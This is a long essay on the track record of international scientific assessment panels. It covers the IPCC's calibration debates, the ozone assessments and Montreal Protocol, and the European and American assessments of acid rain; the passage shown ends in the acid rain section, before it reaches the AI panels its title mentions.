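# How accurate international scientific assessment panels have been, and what their record implies for panels on AI

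## What assessment panels do and how their accuracy can be judged

An assessment panel is a standing or recurring group of experts that governments set up to judge what is known about a question. Its members review the published research and report what they believe it supports and how sure they are. They do not make policy. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Others cover atomic radiation, the ozone layer and the loss of species, and two now cover artificial intelligence.

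Governments want assessment panels because ministers and diplomats cannot check the science themselves and tend to distrust findings from another government's laboratories. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as an organised effort to gather knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. Because panels publish their reports, outsiders can later compare them with events, which they cannot do with private advice to a minister. Some panels have now published for long enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

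### From radioactive fallout to AI

The history of these panels begins with nuclear weapons tests. In the mid-1950s scientists were warning their governments about fallout, and the UN General Assembly responded on 3 December 1955 by adopting the resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* without a vote. The resolution founded the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which first met in March 1956. The committee assesses how much ionising radiation people receive and how it affects them. It leaves the benefits of nuclear technology and the rules for protection to other bodies.

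The UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) credits UNSCEAR's 1958 and 1962 reports with providing the scientific basis for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But a press office wrote the piece to mark an anniversary, and the dates show only that the reports came before the treaty. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, put more weight on the committee's design. UNSCEAR supplies the data, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency turn the data into standards. Velasco and colleagues think this separation helped the committee keep its authority through decades of geopolitical tension.

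The founders of later panels kept the separation but changed much else. The ozone panels work under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The IPCC dates from 1988. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, draws on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as journal articles. The newest examples are the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

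Most designers of later panels have copied the IPCC's structure or argued with it. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC, and its members are governments, 195 of them by its own count. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, assessing published literature instead of doing their own research. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. A full round of reports takes five to eight years. Each report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. The IPCC (2024) describes the results as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that the scientists may describe what a choice would lead to but do not tell governments what to choose.

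The IPCC's seventh assessment round began in July 2023 and has gone badly. Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) records that in January 2026 the United States announced it would leave the IPCC and 65 other organisations. The members also met six times in a row without settling both a budget and a publication timetable. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they agreed the 2027 budget on 4 December and put off the timetable until March. They disagree about whether the reports should appear in time for the 2028 stocktake of the world's climate efforts.

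### What kind of claim is it?

A panel's report mixes several kinds of claim, and no single test suits them all.

One can check an observation, such as a measured fall in ozone over a given place, against later and better measurements. A claim about cause is harder to judge, because nobody can rerun the Earth without the suspected cause. One can still ask whether rival explanations have survived later evidence, and whether the proposed cause also explains things that its supporters did not know when they proposed it.

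Claims about the future take three forms, which people often confuse. A forecast states what will happen, as when an astronomer forecasts an eclipse. A projection states what will happen if certain conditions hold. "At this rate of spending the account will be empty by June" is a projection, and a person who hears it and stops spending has not refuted it. Climate models produce projections. As Dialogue Earth explains, scientists use them to work out how the climate would respond to given inputs, such as a certain quantity of greenhouse gas. A scenario is one internally consistent story of the future, offered without a claim that it will happen. The IPCC assigned no probabilities to the emissions scenarios it published in 2000. It therefore makes little sense to call one of those scenarios wrong, but it is fair to ask whether the whole set was wide enough to include what happened, and whether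 readers could tell which scenarios were far-fetched.

Claims about cost and feasibility, for instance that an industry could halve its pollution for a given sum, can be tested only if somebody tries to do it. An estimate that is too high may never be tested if it deters governments from acting, but the error will soon become clear if they act anyway. The record of tested estimates is therefore skewed.

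Projections are the hardest to judge in practice, because they can miss for reasons unrelated to the science. Suppose a panel assumes that greenhouse gases and other influences will add 1.0 watt per square metre to the Earth's energy balance over 25 years, and projects 0.5°C of warming. Emissions then grow more slowly than the panel assumed, the added energy is only 0.6 watts per square metre, and the planet warms by 0.3°C. The panel overestimated the warming by two thirds, but only because it overestimated emissions. Its physics implied 0.5°C of warming for each added watt per square metre, which matches what happened.

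The opposite case is easier to misjudge. Suppose that the added energy is again 0.6 watts but the planet warms by 0.5°C. The panel's temperature projection is now correct, but only because it overestimated the added energy and greatly underestimated the climate's sensitivity, and the two mistakes cancelled out. A fair scorer therefore checks the assumed conditions and the calculated response separately. When a panel's warning leads governments to act and the assumed conditions don't come true as a result, a simple comparison of projection and outcome will count the panel's success as an error.

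### Calibration

Many claims in these reports come with a stated level of confidence, which can be judged by its calibration, meaning how well it matches the results. If a panel is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% chance should prove true.

If a panel rates twenty claims "likely", which in the IPCC's usage means a chance of at least 66%, about thirteen or more should hold. Luck can easily shift the count by about two either way, so eleven would not be worrying. Nine or fewer would be a bad sign, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if the claims were independent and each had a 66% chance of holding.

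If all twenty of a panel's "likely" claims turn out to be true, that suggests the panel was too timid. If each claim had a 66% chance of being true, the probability that all twenty were true would be 0.66 to the twentieth power, or about 1 in 4,000. If each had a 95% chance, it would be 36%. The panel's members probably knew more than they were willing to state. They said nothing false, because "likely" sets only a minimum probability, but a stronger word would have been more useful to a government deciding how high to build a sea wall.

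This calculation assumes that the twenty claims are independent. If they all follow from one underlying fact, such as continued global warming, they will hold or fail together. The probability that all twenty hold is then 66%, and we learn almost nothing from that result.

In 2011 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and the climate scientist James Annan disagreed about how to judge the IPCC's findings. Pielke and Rachael Jonassen had catalogued all 2,744 findings in the IPCC's 2007 reports. In the physical-science volume they counted 360 with a stated likelihood, and they calculated from the IPCC's own probabilities that about 100 of these, or 28%, should eventually be overturned. *How Many Findings of the IPCC AR4 WG I are Incorrect?* (Pielke 2011) gave 28% as the answer. Annan replied on the blog julesandjames (2011) that this was a plain mistake. If someone says a fair die will "likely"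 land between one and five, and it lands on six, the statement was still correct because the odds were as stated. Probabilistic claims can be scored against outcomes only in large sets, and a well-calibrated set must include about as many failures as its stated probabilities imply.

Annan had the stronger argument, and he was also right on a smaller point. Pielke and Jonassen wrote that the expected share of failures would rise if the findings were linked, but links widen the spread around the expected share without changing the share itself. Pielke objected, with some force, that a panel must not be able to use probabilities to escape accountability altogether. Annan replied that a few hundred claims are enough to judge a panel by. He also guessed that more than 72% of the IPCC's statements would come true and that the panel would turn out to have been too cautious.

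Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) reached a similar view by studying the IPCC's wording, which they called "remarkably conservative". The average confidence was medium and the average likelihood no stronger than "likely". They attributed this to the IPCC's own guidance, the complexity of the research and exposure to politically motivated debates. But medium confidence is too cautious only if claims with that rating prove correct more often than the phrase implies, and checking this requires following up the claims.

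Some claims can never be checked for accuracy. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, criticized authors for attaching confidence ratings to statements too vague for evidence to contradict.

### Deep uncertainty

Calibration is possible only when experts can put a probability on a claim. Deep uncertainty means that they cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes.

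Suppose a town council wants a bridge to last a hundred years. Its engineers can give decent odds for floods because they have long records of the river and agree on how to use them. The council also asks how much traffic the bridge will carry in its last decade. One adviser extends the population curve, another expects most people to work at home by then, and a third doubts that there will be cars. They have no data to help them choose between these possibilities, and none of them is sure that the list is complete. An average of their three numbers would look like an estimate but mean very little.

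A council that cannot predict how much traffic a bridge will carry can still act sensibly, for example by building foundations wide enough to take another lane. Similarly, a panel that cannot estimate a probability can still be useful by describing what might happen. Anyone scoring the panel then has to check whether its members admitted that they did not know, and whether the outcome was among the possibilities they described. Over the past twenty-five years, the IPCC has adopted methods for describing possibilities without assigning them probabilities, partly so that its authors can report those in which they have little confidence but which would matter a great deal if they came true.

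### Why governments may ignore an accurate report

Policy uptake is governments' use of an assessment in treaties, laws or spending. The research gives good reason not to treat uptake as a measure of an assessment's quality.

Clark and colleagues led a programme of several years that compared assessments of climate, biodiversity, acid rain and water. They first expected the content of the reports, and the links between their writers and users, to explain most of the differences in influence. They changed their minds midway and concluded that getting the science right was one of three conditions, all judged by users. *Credibility* means that users believe the information is sound. *Salience* means that they think it bears on a decision they face. *Legitimacy* means that they regard the process as fair and think it took account of their concerns. An assessment seemed to need enough of all three,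 and even that did not guarantee influence. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) links the same qualities to the way institutions manage the boundary between knowledge and action. Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to develop propositions, not to test them, so the framework is best taken as a well-informed guide.

It does explain why a correct report can have little influence. Officials may already be committed to a course of action, or have time only for the most pressing issues. They may also suspect that the experts serve a rival's interests. In the programme's case studies, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal management in Maine and Hawai‘i, though they contributed to slower changes there. In Zimbabwe, some farmers used rainfall forecasts to plan their planting and others did not, a difference that the forecasts alone cannot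 explain.

Efforts to strengthen one quality can weaken another. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections, Hughes writes that governments come to feel that they own the IPCC's findings because they commission the reports, comment on the drafts and approve the summaries. This helps with legitimacy, but it also means that the authors must accommodate every strongly held objection. Hughes also observes that the politics around the IPCC's work has grown along with governments' interest in it.

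### Two traps in keeping score

It is easy to misjudge a panel by looking only at its famous hits or misses. A perfectly calibrated panel that makes a hundred independent claims at 90% confidence should still get about ten wrong, so a critic could list only the errors and an admirer only the successes. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing which claims to check before looking at the results. Pielke and Jonassen recommended something close to this, an independent group that would evaluate each IPCC finding as it appeared and track what happened to it.

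The other mistake is to judge too early. Temperatures vary from year to year, and a writer on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate points out that many different statements about a noisy record can be true at once, though very few of them are useful for predicting the future. Friedman, in *Have Past IPCC Temperature Projections/Predictions Been Accurate?*, compared the projections in successive IPCC reports with the warming up to 2018 and found that they looked better than they had in 2014. The projections had not changed, but four more years of measurements had come in. Friedman still thought the test was weak, since a theory can get a rough trend right without being right about much else.

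Waiting to see whether a panel's claims prove correct gives a biased picture of its accuracy at first, because the claims that can be checked earliest tend to concern things that change quickly and are already measured well. A claim about the year 2100 cannot be checked until decades after the governments that commissioned the assessment have had to make their decisions.

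## The ozone panels: a missed hole, a treaty and a recovery forecast

Committees published numerical predictions about the ozone layer fifty years ago, and later measurements have shown whether many of them were right. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. The air contains very little of it, and most is in the stratosphere, where it is most concentrated about 25 kilometres up. It absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage the DNA of living things. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers used from the 1930s in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. They are non-flammable and non-toxic, and they react with almost nothing.

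In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone calculated that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of almost no chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can repeat the process. Albritton, a US government scientist who later co-chaired the ozone assessments, said in a talk, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, that each chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Most of these compounds stay in the air for about a century, so ozone would go on disappearing for decades after production stopped.

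### Estimates from 2% to 16%

Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences, which were national rather than international panels, estimated four times in eight years how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the 1979 committee had raised the 1976 estimate from 7.5% to 16.5% and expected half of the loss within 30 years. The estimate then fell to 5 to 9% in March 1982 and 2 to 4% in February 1984, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

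The theory barely changed in those years, but the numbers used in it did. A chlorine atom in the stratosphere spends most of its time in compounds that don't destroy ozone, chiefly hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Ozone loss therefore depends on how much chlorine is free at any moment, which is determined by reactions among chlorine, nitrogen and hydrogen compounds. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported at least 192 of these reactions, plus another 48 that need light, and noted that chemists had only recently measured accurate rates for most of them. In 1977 a laboratory measurement showed that one of them, between the hydroperoxyl radical and nitric oxide, ran many times faster than chemists had assumed, which sharply raised the calculated ozone loss. Most later measurements happened to lower it again.

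Other gases also affected the predicted ozone loss. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane ties up some chlorine. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an international assessment that NASA and NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, organised with UN bodies, included scenarios in which other gases increased, CFC use continued and total ozone rose. This may be why *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, says the academy had concluded by 1984 that ozone might increase, whereas the chronology gives the academy's estimate as a loss of 2 to 4%.

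The academy's estimates were poorly calibrated. Its 1982 and 1984 ranges do not overlap, though neither the atmosphere nor the basic theory had changed in those two years. Such ranges can account for uncertainty about the speed of the reactions in a model, but not for reactions that nobody has thought to include. A British government report of the same period was more careful. According to Jacobs, it said ozone loss was too poorly understood for such estimates to mean much.

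Industry preferred the low numbers. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that CFC makers "jumped all over" them, and Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes members of Congress using the 1982 report to argue against regulation. A 1981 chemical industry assessment, now among UNEP's documents, cited calculations showing no significant change in ozone until after 2000. Some evidence supported the industry's position. Three groups of statisticians, one of them at the CFC producer DuPont, had analysed ground measurements for the 1970s and found small increases in ozone, all too small to distinguish from zero.

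### The hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, Antarctica, showing that ozone there in September and October was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The layer recovered towards the end of each spring and collapsed again the next spring. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), the Senate testimony of the chief US negotiator, says the team had hesitated to publish because the figures looked too fantastic. It adds that the British government, which opposed controls on CFCs, then stopped paying for the work. American chemical companies replaced the funding because they wanted to know the results, even though they hoped to escape regulation.

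Benedick also tells the best-known story about the hole, that satellites passed over it for years while computers discarded the low readings as errors. NASA scientists have since disputed part of this, saying the software flagged the readings for checking but did not delete them. According to the chronology, Donald Heath of NASA showed satellite images of the hole in August 1985, three months after the British paper appeared. In both accounts the software was set up to treat such low values as implausible, and the readings from the old ground instrument were published first.

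No model had predicted anything like the ozone hole. The modellers had included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of solid particles, which hardly seemed to matter in such dry air. In the Antarctic winter, a belt of strong wind called the polar vortex seals off the air above the continent, which becomes so cold that thin clouds of ice and frozen acid form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react with each other as gases, but they do react on the surfaces of the cloud particles, producing molecular chlorine. Much of the nitrogen that would normally bind the chlorine again stays frozen in the particles. When the sun returns in September, its light splits the chlorine molecules, and the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986.

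The effect was also abrupt, which the earlier estimates had given no reason to expect. Benedick puts the natural concentration of chlorine over Antarctica at 0.6 parts per billion, and says that it had tripled without visible harm before ozone began to collapse at about two parts per billion. The academy's committees had argued over whether the average global loss, far in the future, would be nearer 2% or 16%. None of them described a 40% loss in one region within ten years, so they fail both the test of calibration and the test suited to deep uncertainty.

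They still deserve some credit, because chlorine from CFCs did destroy ozone. The simple theory placed most of the damage above 30 kilometres, where one ground network had measured a decline of about 7.5%. Albritton reports that theory predicted roughly this decline for the period.

### A treaty signed before the answer was in

The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, two years after an academy report that, according to NJIT, confirmed the hypothesis but advised delaying regulation. The ban temporarily reduced world emissions. By the mid-1980s they were growing again at several percent a year, and governments began negotiating a treaty in December 1986.

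Albritton's account of what scientists told the negotiators is valuable because it was written so soon afterwards. The scientists gave a separate projection for each assumed path of emissions. If emissions went on growing at 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. If governments froze emissions, the average loss would be 2% at most, provided that carbon dioxide and methane kept rising. But the loss would vary with latitude. Even with a freeze, the models gave a loss of under 1% at the equator, 4% at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7% at that of Oslo, well outside natural variation. The scientists therefore advised that emissions would have to be cut, not just frozen, to keep losses in the north within the natural range. They added that, because the gases last so long, a modest cut at once would do more good than a drastic one later.

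Scientists did not present the hole as a reason for the treaty because they still disagreed about its cause. Some thought that shifting winds could explain it without any chlorine. Scientists also disagreed about whether ozone was already falling elsewhere. One group trusted the satellite readings, which showed large losses. The other replied that the satellite's sensor drifted, that dust from the El Chichón eruption of 1982 had disturbed some of the ground instruments, and that six or seven years was too short to show a trend.

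On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol anyway. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels around 1990, then cut it to 80% of those levels by 1994 and 50% by 1999. That month, aircraft were measuring chlorine compounds and ozone inside the hole over Antarctica. The first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high.

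The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group under NASA and NOAA, reported in March 1988. It had corrected the ground stations' records station by station and checked the satellite data against them. The satellite had drifted and exaggerated the ozone loss, but the corrected ground records also showed a loss, of roughly 2 to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over the heavily populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. By Benedick's account, the models at the time of the negotiations had projected no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emissions. Within two weeks of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

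The panel's findings also showed that the new treaty was too weak. Benedick explains that holding chlorine at its existing level of three parts per billion would have made the hole permanent. Concentrations had to return to two parts per billion or less, which the treaty's 50% cut could not achieve. The models behind the treaty had underestimated ozone loss.

### Three panels, and a way to change the rules

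The negotiators expected the science to change, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. At least every four years, experts must assess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics, and the parties then reconsider the controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Speeding up the cuts in a chemical already on the list requires only an adjustment, which a qualified majority can pass if consensus fails and which binds every party without fresh ratification. The parties used adjustments in London in 1990 to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. According to Benedick, the list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

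Three panels now carry out the assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of extra ultraviolet radiation on health, crops, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, formed in 1990 from two groups, judges what can replace the controlled chemicals, how soon and at what price. Each of its committees covers one field of use, such as refrigeration, foams or fire-fighting, and many of the members work for companies in that field.

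The scientific panel keeps government delegates out of its drafting. NOAA's published timetable for the 2026 assessment includes two rounds of drafts, an outside review in April and a July meeting in Geneva, where scientists settled the Executive Summary. Governments argue about what to do with the text, but unlike at the IPCC, they do not negotiate its wording or approve it line by line.

### Did the technology panel get it right?

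In 1989 the technology experts judged it feasible to eliminate about 95% of the controlled CFCs by 2000. Industrial countries ended CFC production at the start of 1996, except for small exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. Progress exceeded expectations by more on halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 treaty had only frozen them because no good substitute existed, yet industrial countries stopped making them in 1994, before CFCs, and relied on recycled stocks.

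Benedick told the Senate that solutions came "much sooner, and at considerably lower cost" than forecasters had predicted. He had negotiated the treaty himself and gave no figures for cost, but the dates and his examples support him on speed. AT&T found that a liquid derived from citrus fruit could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. Nortel, IBM and Motorola re-examined their factories and found ways to manage without the solvent.

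The forecasters were not wholly to blame for the error. Before the treaty, companies had little reason to look for substitutes that cost more than CFCs. The treaty made it certain that the CFC market would shrink, so a substitute became very valuable. Forecasting costs in 1986 therefore partly meant forecasting how hard firms would try to replace CFCs, which the treaty changed. The technology panel had an advantage over outside economists here, because its members were often the engineers working on the replacements and knew of successes before the trade press did. Their employers also had commercial interests at stake.

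Two problems proved harder than expected. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to fight fires, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) attributes to the lack of effective alternatives. The more serious problem is feedstocks, controlled chemicals that factories use up to make other chemicals. The parties exempted feedstocks from the controls because they assumed that only 0.5% of production would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6%, about seven times as much, and production has risen. The experts therefore overestimated the difficulty of giving up CFCs but underestimated feedstock leaks, which no rule gave anyone a reason to monitor.

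### When will the ozone layer recover?

Since the 1990s the scientific panel has projected dates for recovery, which it defines as a return to 1980 levels. The projections assume that countries comply with the treaty.

| Assessment | Antarctic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | around 2050 | 2044, for chlorine at middle latitudes |
| 2006 | about 2065 | 2049, for chlorine at middle latitudes |
| 2014 | somewhat after mid-century | before mid-century |
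| 2018 | 2060s | 2030s in the Arctic and northern middle latitudes, about 2050 in the southern |
| 2022 | about 2066 | about 2045 in the Arctic, 2040 for the rest of the world |

The dates in the right-hand column aren't directly comparable, because the earlier ones are for the chemicals and the later ones are for ozone itself. The two can differ by decades. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which helps ozone there recover before the chlorine has gone.

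The largest revision came in 2006, when the panel moved its forecast of Antarctic recovery about fifteen years later. It had found more CFCs than expected in old refrigerators and foams, which leak them slowly, and had allowed for the longer time air takes to reach the polar stratosphere. The Antarctic date has hardly changed since, but the Arctic date moved about a decade later between 2018 and 2022. Nearly all the large revisions have been towards later recovery, which suggests that the early dates were somewhat optimistic, but they are small compared with the swings in forecasts before 1985. Chemists now know the main reactions, and the largest uncertainty is how much people will emit.

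NOAA's page for the newest *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has the Executive Summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. Reimann and colleagues calculate that the feedstock leaks, if they continue at the present rate, could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) also lists spacecraft debris as a threat and reports that full recovery could slip towards the 2070s.

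Nobody can yet check the forecast of recovery by 2066, but we can check whether the trend is in the right direction. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since come about a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole itself varies more from year to year. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with at most 36.7 million tons of ozone missing, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A year later, an unusually large polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) quotes the NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that this hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 peak. His estimate relies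 on a model, but one that has passed many more tests than the models of 1984. Newman also notes that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, a sign of recovery that depends less on a single year's weather.

### The CFC-11 alarm

A recovery date assumes compliance with the treaty, and measurements published in 2018 showed that somebody was not complying. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow foam, was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, when production should have been near zero. They found that leaks from old foam could not account for the increase, which meant that somebody was making the gas.

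Investigators from a campaign group soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase in global emissions to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level a decade earlier.

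This is the best evidence that the panels' projections are useful as well as roughly right. The scientists could recognise the anomaly only because they had a numerical projection of how fast the gas should disappear. However, about six years passed between the first extra emissions and publication, and the stations could locate no more than about half the source, because the network covers much of the world thinly. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations in regions that lack them, but could not agree on the arrangements. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also faced a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, whose measured levels are higher than countries' declared emissions would explain. The parties asked the scientific panel to investigate further.

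### Why did the treaty work?

The parties have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they control, by the Secretariat's count, which has also avoided a good deal of warming. Benedick calls science the indispensable element in this success. In one sense he must be right, as nobody would have suspected CFCs without Molina and Rowland. But policy did not follow the size of the official estimates of ozone loss, which were highest in 1979 and lowest in 1984. The United States banned CFC aerosols when the estimate was 7.5%, took no comparable step when it was 16.5%, and pressed for a treaty when it was close to its lowest. Pielke takes the early history as a case of policymakers choosing to act before scientists agreed. By 1986, emissions were growing again and a hole had been found over Antarctica. The scientists kept the hole out of their formal advice, but the negotiators knew about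 it from the newspapers.

Another explanation is that industry had promising substitutes and good reason to think it could sell them, although they were not fully ready. An alliance of some 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in principle in September 1986, three months before the talks opened and well before anybody had settled the cause of the hole. DuPont had studied alternatives in the 1970s and shelved them, and American firms feared a strict national law that would not bind their European competitors. But Benedick says the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and in 1989 fifteen producers were still jointly paying for tests of whether the alternatives were safe, according to that year's scientific assessment.

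The small number of producers also helped, because a treaty that regulates a few dozen factories is easier to negotiate and police than one that regulates every driver. But a few large firms can also gain too much influence over a government. The European Community's position rested largely on the claims of three or four companies, and Benedick's team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The small number of producers better explains why a deal was possible than why it came in 1987.

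The treaty succeeded largely because its parties could adjust it, though this does little to explain why they signed it. The cuts agreed in Montreal would have left the hole in place permanently, because the science behind them was wrong in a way that no negotiator could have known. The parties corrected the error within three years because they had already agreed when to review the cuts, who would advise them and how they would vote. If every change to the 1987 numbers had required a new round of ratification, the accurate assessments of 1988 and 1989 might have taken a decade to have an effect.

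The rules are not enough by themselves, though. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks, which fall under the same treaty and panels. The evidence was newer and less familiar than the evidence on CFCs had been in 1990. But the chemical industry also has no substitutes that it is eager to sell, and its plants now use more feedstocks every year.

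## Acid rain: two ways of assessing one problem, and a forecast of dying forests

Burning coal and oil releases their sulphur as sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air. Nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations turn into nitric acid. Both acids fall in rain, snow and dust, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the source, and can make lakes too acidic for fish. By the late 1960s scientists in Europe and North America were studying this acid rain, and their governments wanted to know how much harm it did before paying to reduce it. European governments set up a permanent joint process under a treaty and received its results in stages. The US Congress paid for a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), with its main report due at the end. NAPAP was a national programme, not an international panel, but it is a useful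 contrast because it worked on the same problem in the same years.

### Europe: measure together, then negotiate

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that Europe's sulphur emissions were making rain and lakes more acidic. Sweden took the matter to the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, where most delegates thought of sulphur dioxide as a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019) recount in *Acid rain and air pollution* that the Swedish delegate persuaded them by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had already travelled between continents.

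Eleven countries then worked out how much sulphur crossed their borders. They added up their emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and modelled how it travelled. The results went into "blame matrices", tables showing how much of the sulphur landing in each country came from each of the others. In 1977 the OECD concluded that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. A permanent monitoring network, EMEP, started that year, with modelling centres in Norway and Moscow. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, and in 1984 they added a protocol to pay for EMEP.

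In their first agreement on emissions, in 1985, the signatories promised to cut sulphur by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. This target was cruder than the science, and it ignored where the sulphur landed and what the cuts cost. Industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis, and in 1988 the Convention's governing body decided that later agreements should start from critical loads. A critical load is the most deposition an ecosystem can bear without significant harm, as far as scientists know.

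Scientists first choose something to protect, such as trout, and look for a simple chemical measurement that tracks its health. For lakes they usually use the water's capacity to neutralise acid, because acid water carries dissolved aluminium that harms fish. For forests they use the ratio of aluminium to calcium in the soil water, because aluminium is toxic to roots. They then work out how much acid can fall before that measurement crosses its limit. A lake on limestone can take far more acid than a lake on granite. Each country mapped its own ecosystems, using manuals that the Netherlands prepared, so no government had to accept a foreign estimate of its own lakes.

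Comparing these maps with actual deposition shows where there is too much sulphur, but not which countries should cut emissions. To work that out, the negotiators used RAINS, a computer model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. It combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, the movement of the sulphur and the critical loads. Negotiators could propose a set of cuts and see which ecosystems it would protect, or choose a level of protection and look for the cheapest cuts that would achieve it.

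Suppose sulphur from two countries exceeds the critical load of a group of lakes by one kilogram per hectare. Either country could remove the excess, the nearer one by cutting 100,000 tonnes of emissions at $400 a tonne, or the farther one by cutting 200,000 tonnes at $300. Cuts cost less per tonne in the farther country, but protecting the lakes that way would cost $60 million instead of $40 million. A flat 30% cut ignores such differences, while RAINS could account for them across the whole continent at once.

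The model became the official basis for the second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. No affordable set of cuts would have met every critical load, so the negotiators worked from a scenario that closed 60% of the gap between 1980 deposition and the critical loads, and each country accepted its own emissions ceiling. Industry often attacked the model's priorities. Grennfelt and colleagues, who were part of the process, think the model kept its authority because countries could check the data.

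European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more from their peak, but the Convention caused only part of the fall. Several Eastern European governments signed the 1985 protocol and did little, and emissions there fell substantially only after communist rule and much of the region's industry collapsed around 1990. The fall in emissions also makes it impossible to test a 1972 Swedish government study's projection that half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical acidity within 50 years if emissions continued on their existing trend.

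### The United States: ten years of research first

Congress founded NAPAP in June 1980. Two months later the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on air pollution, and scientists from both countries began preparing for it. Riordan's *Acid Deposition* describes the dispute from the American side. Both sides accepted that sulphur had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about a hundred Canadian ones. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate to unstudied lakes and to set a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, because they had found no acid lakes below it. The Americans objected that researchers had mostly studied known trouble spots, that nearby smelters might have acidified some of the lakes, and that some Scandinavian lakes were acid at only 10 kilograms. They wanted instead to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each of several levels between 10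 and 40 kilograms. The talks broke down in 1982.

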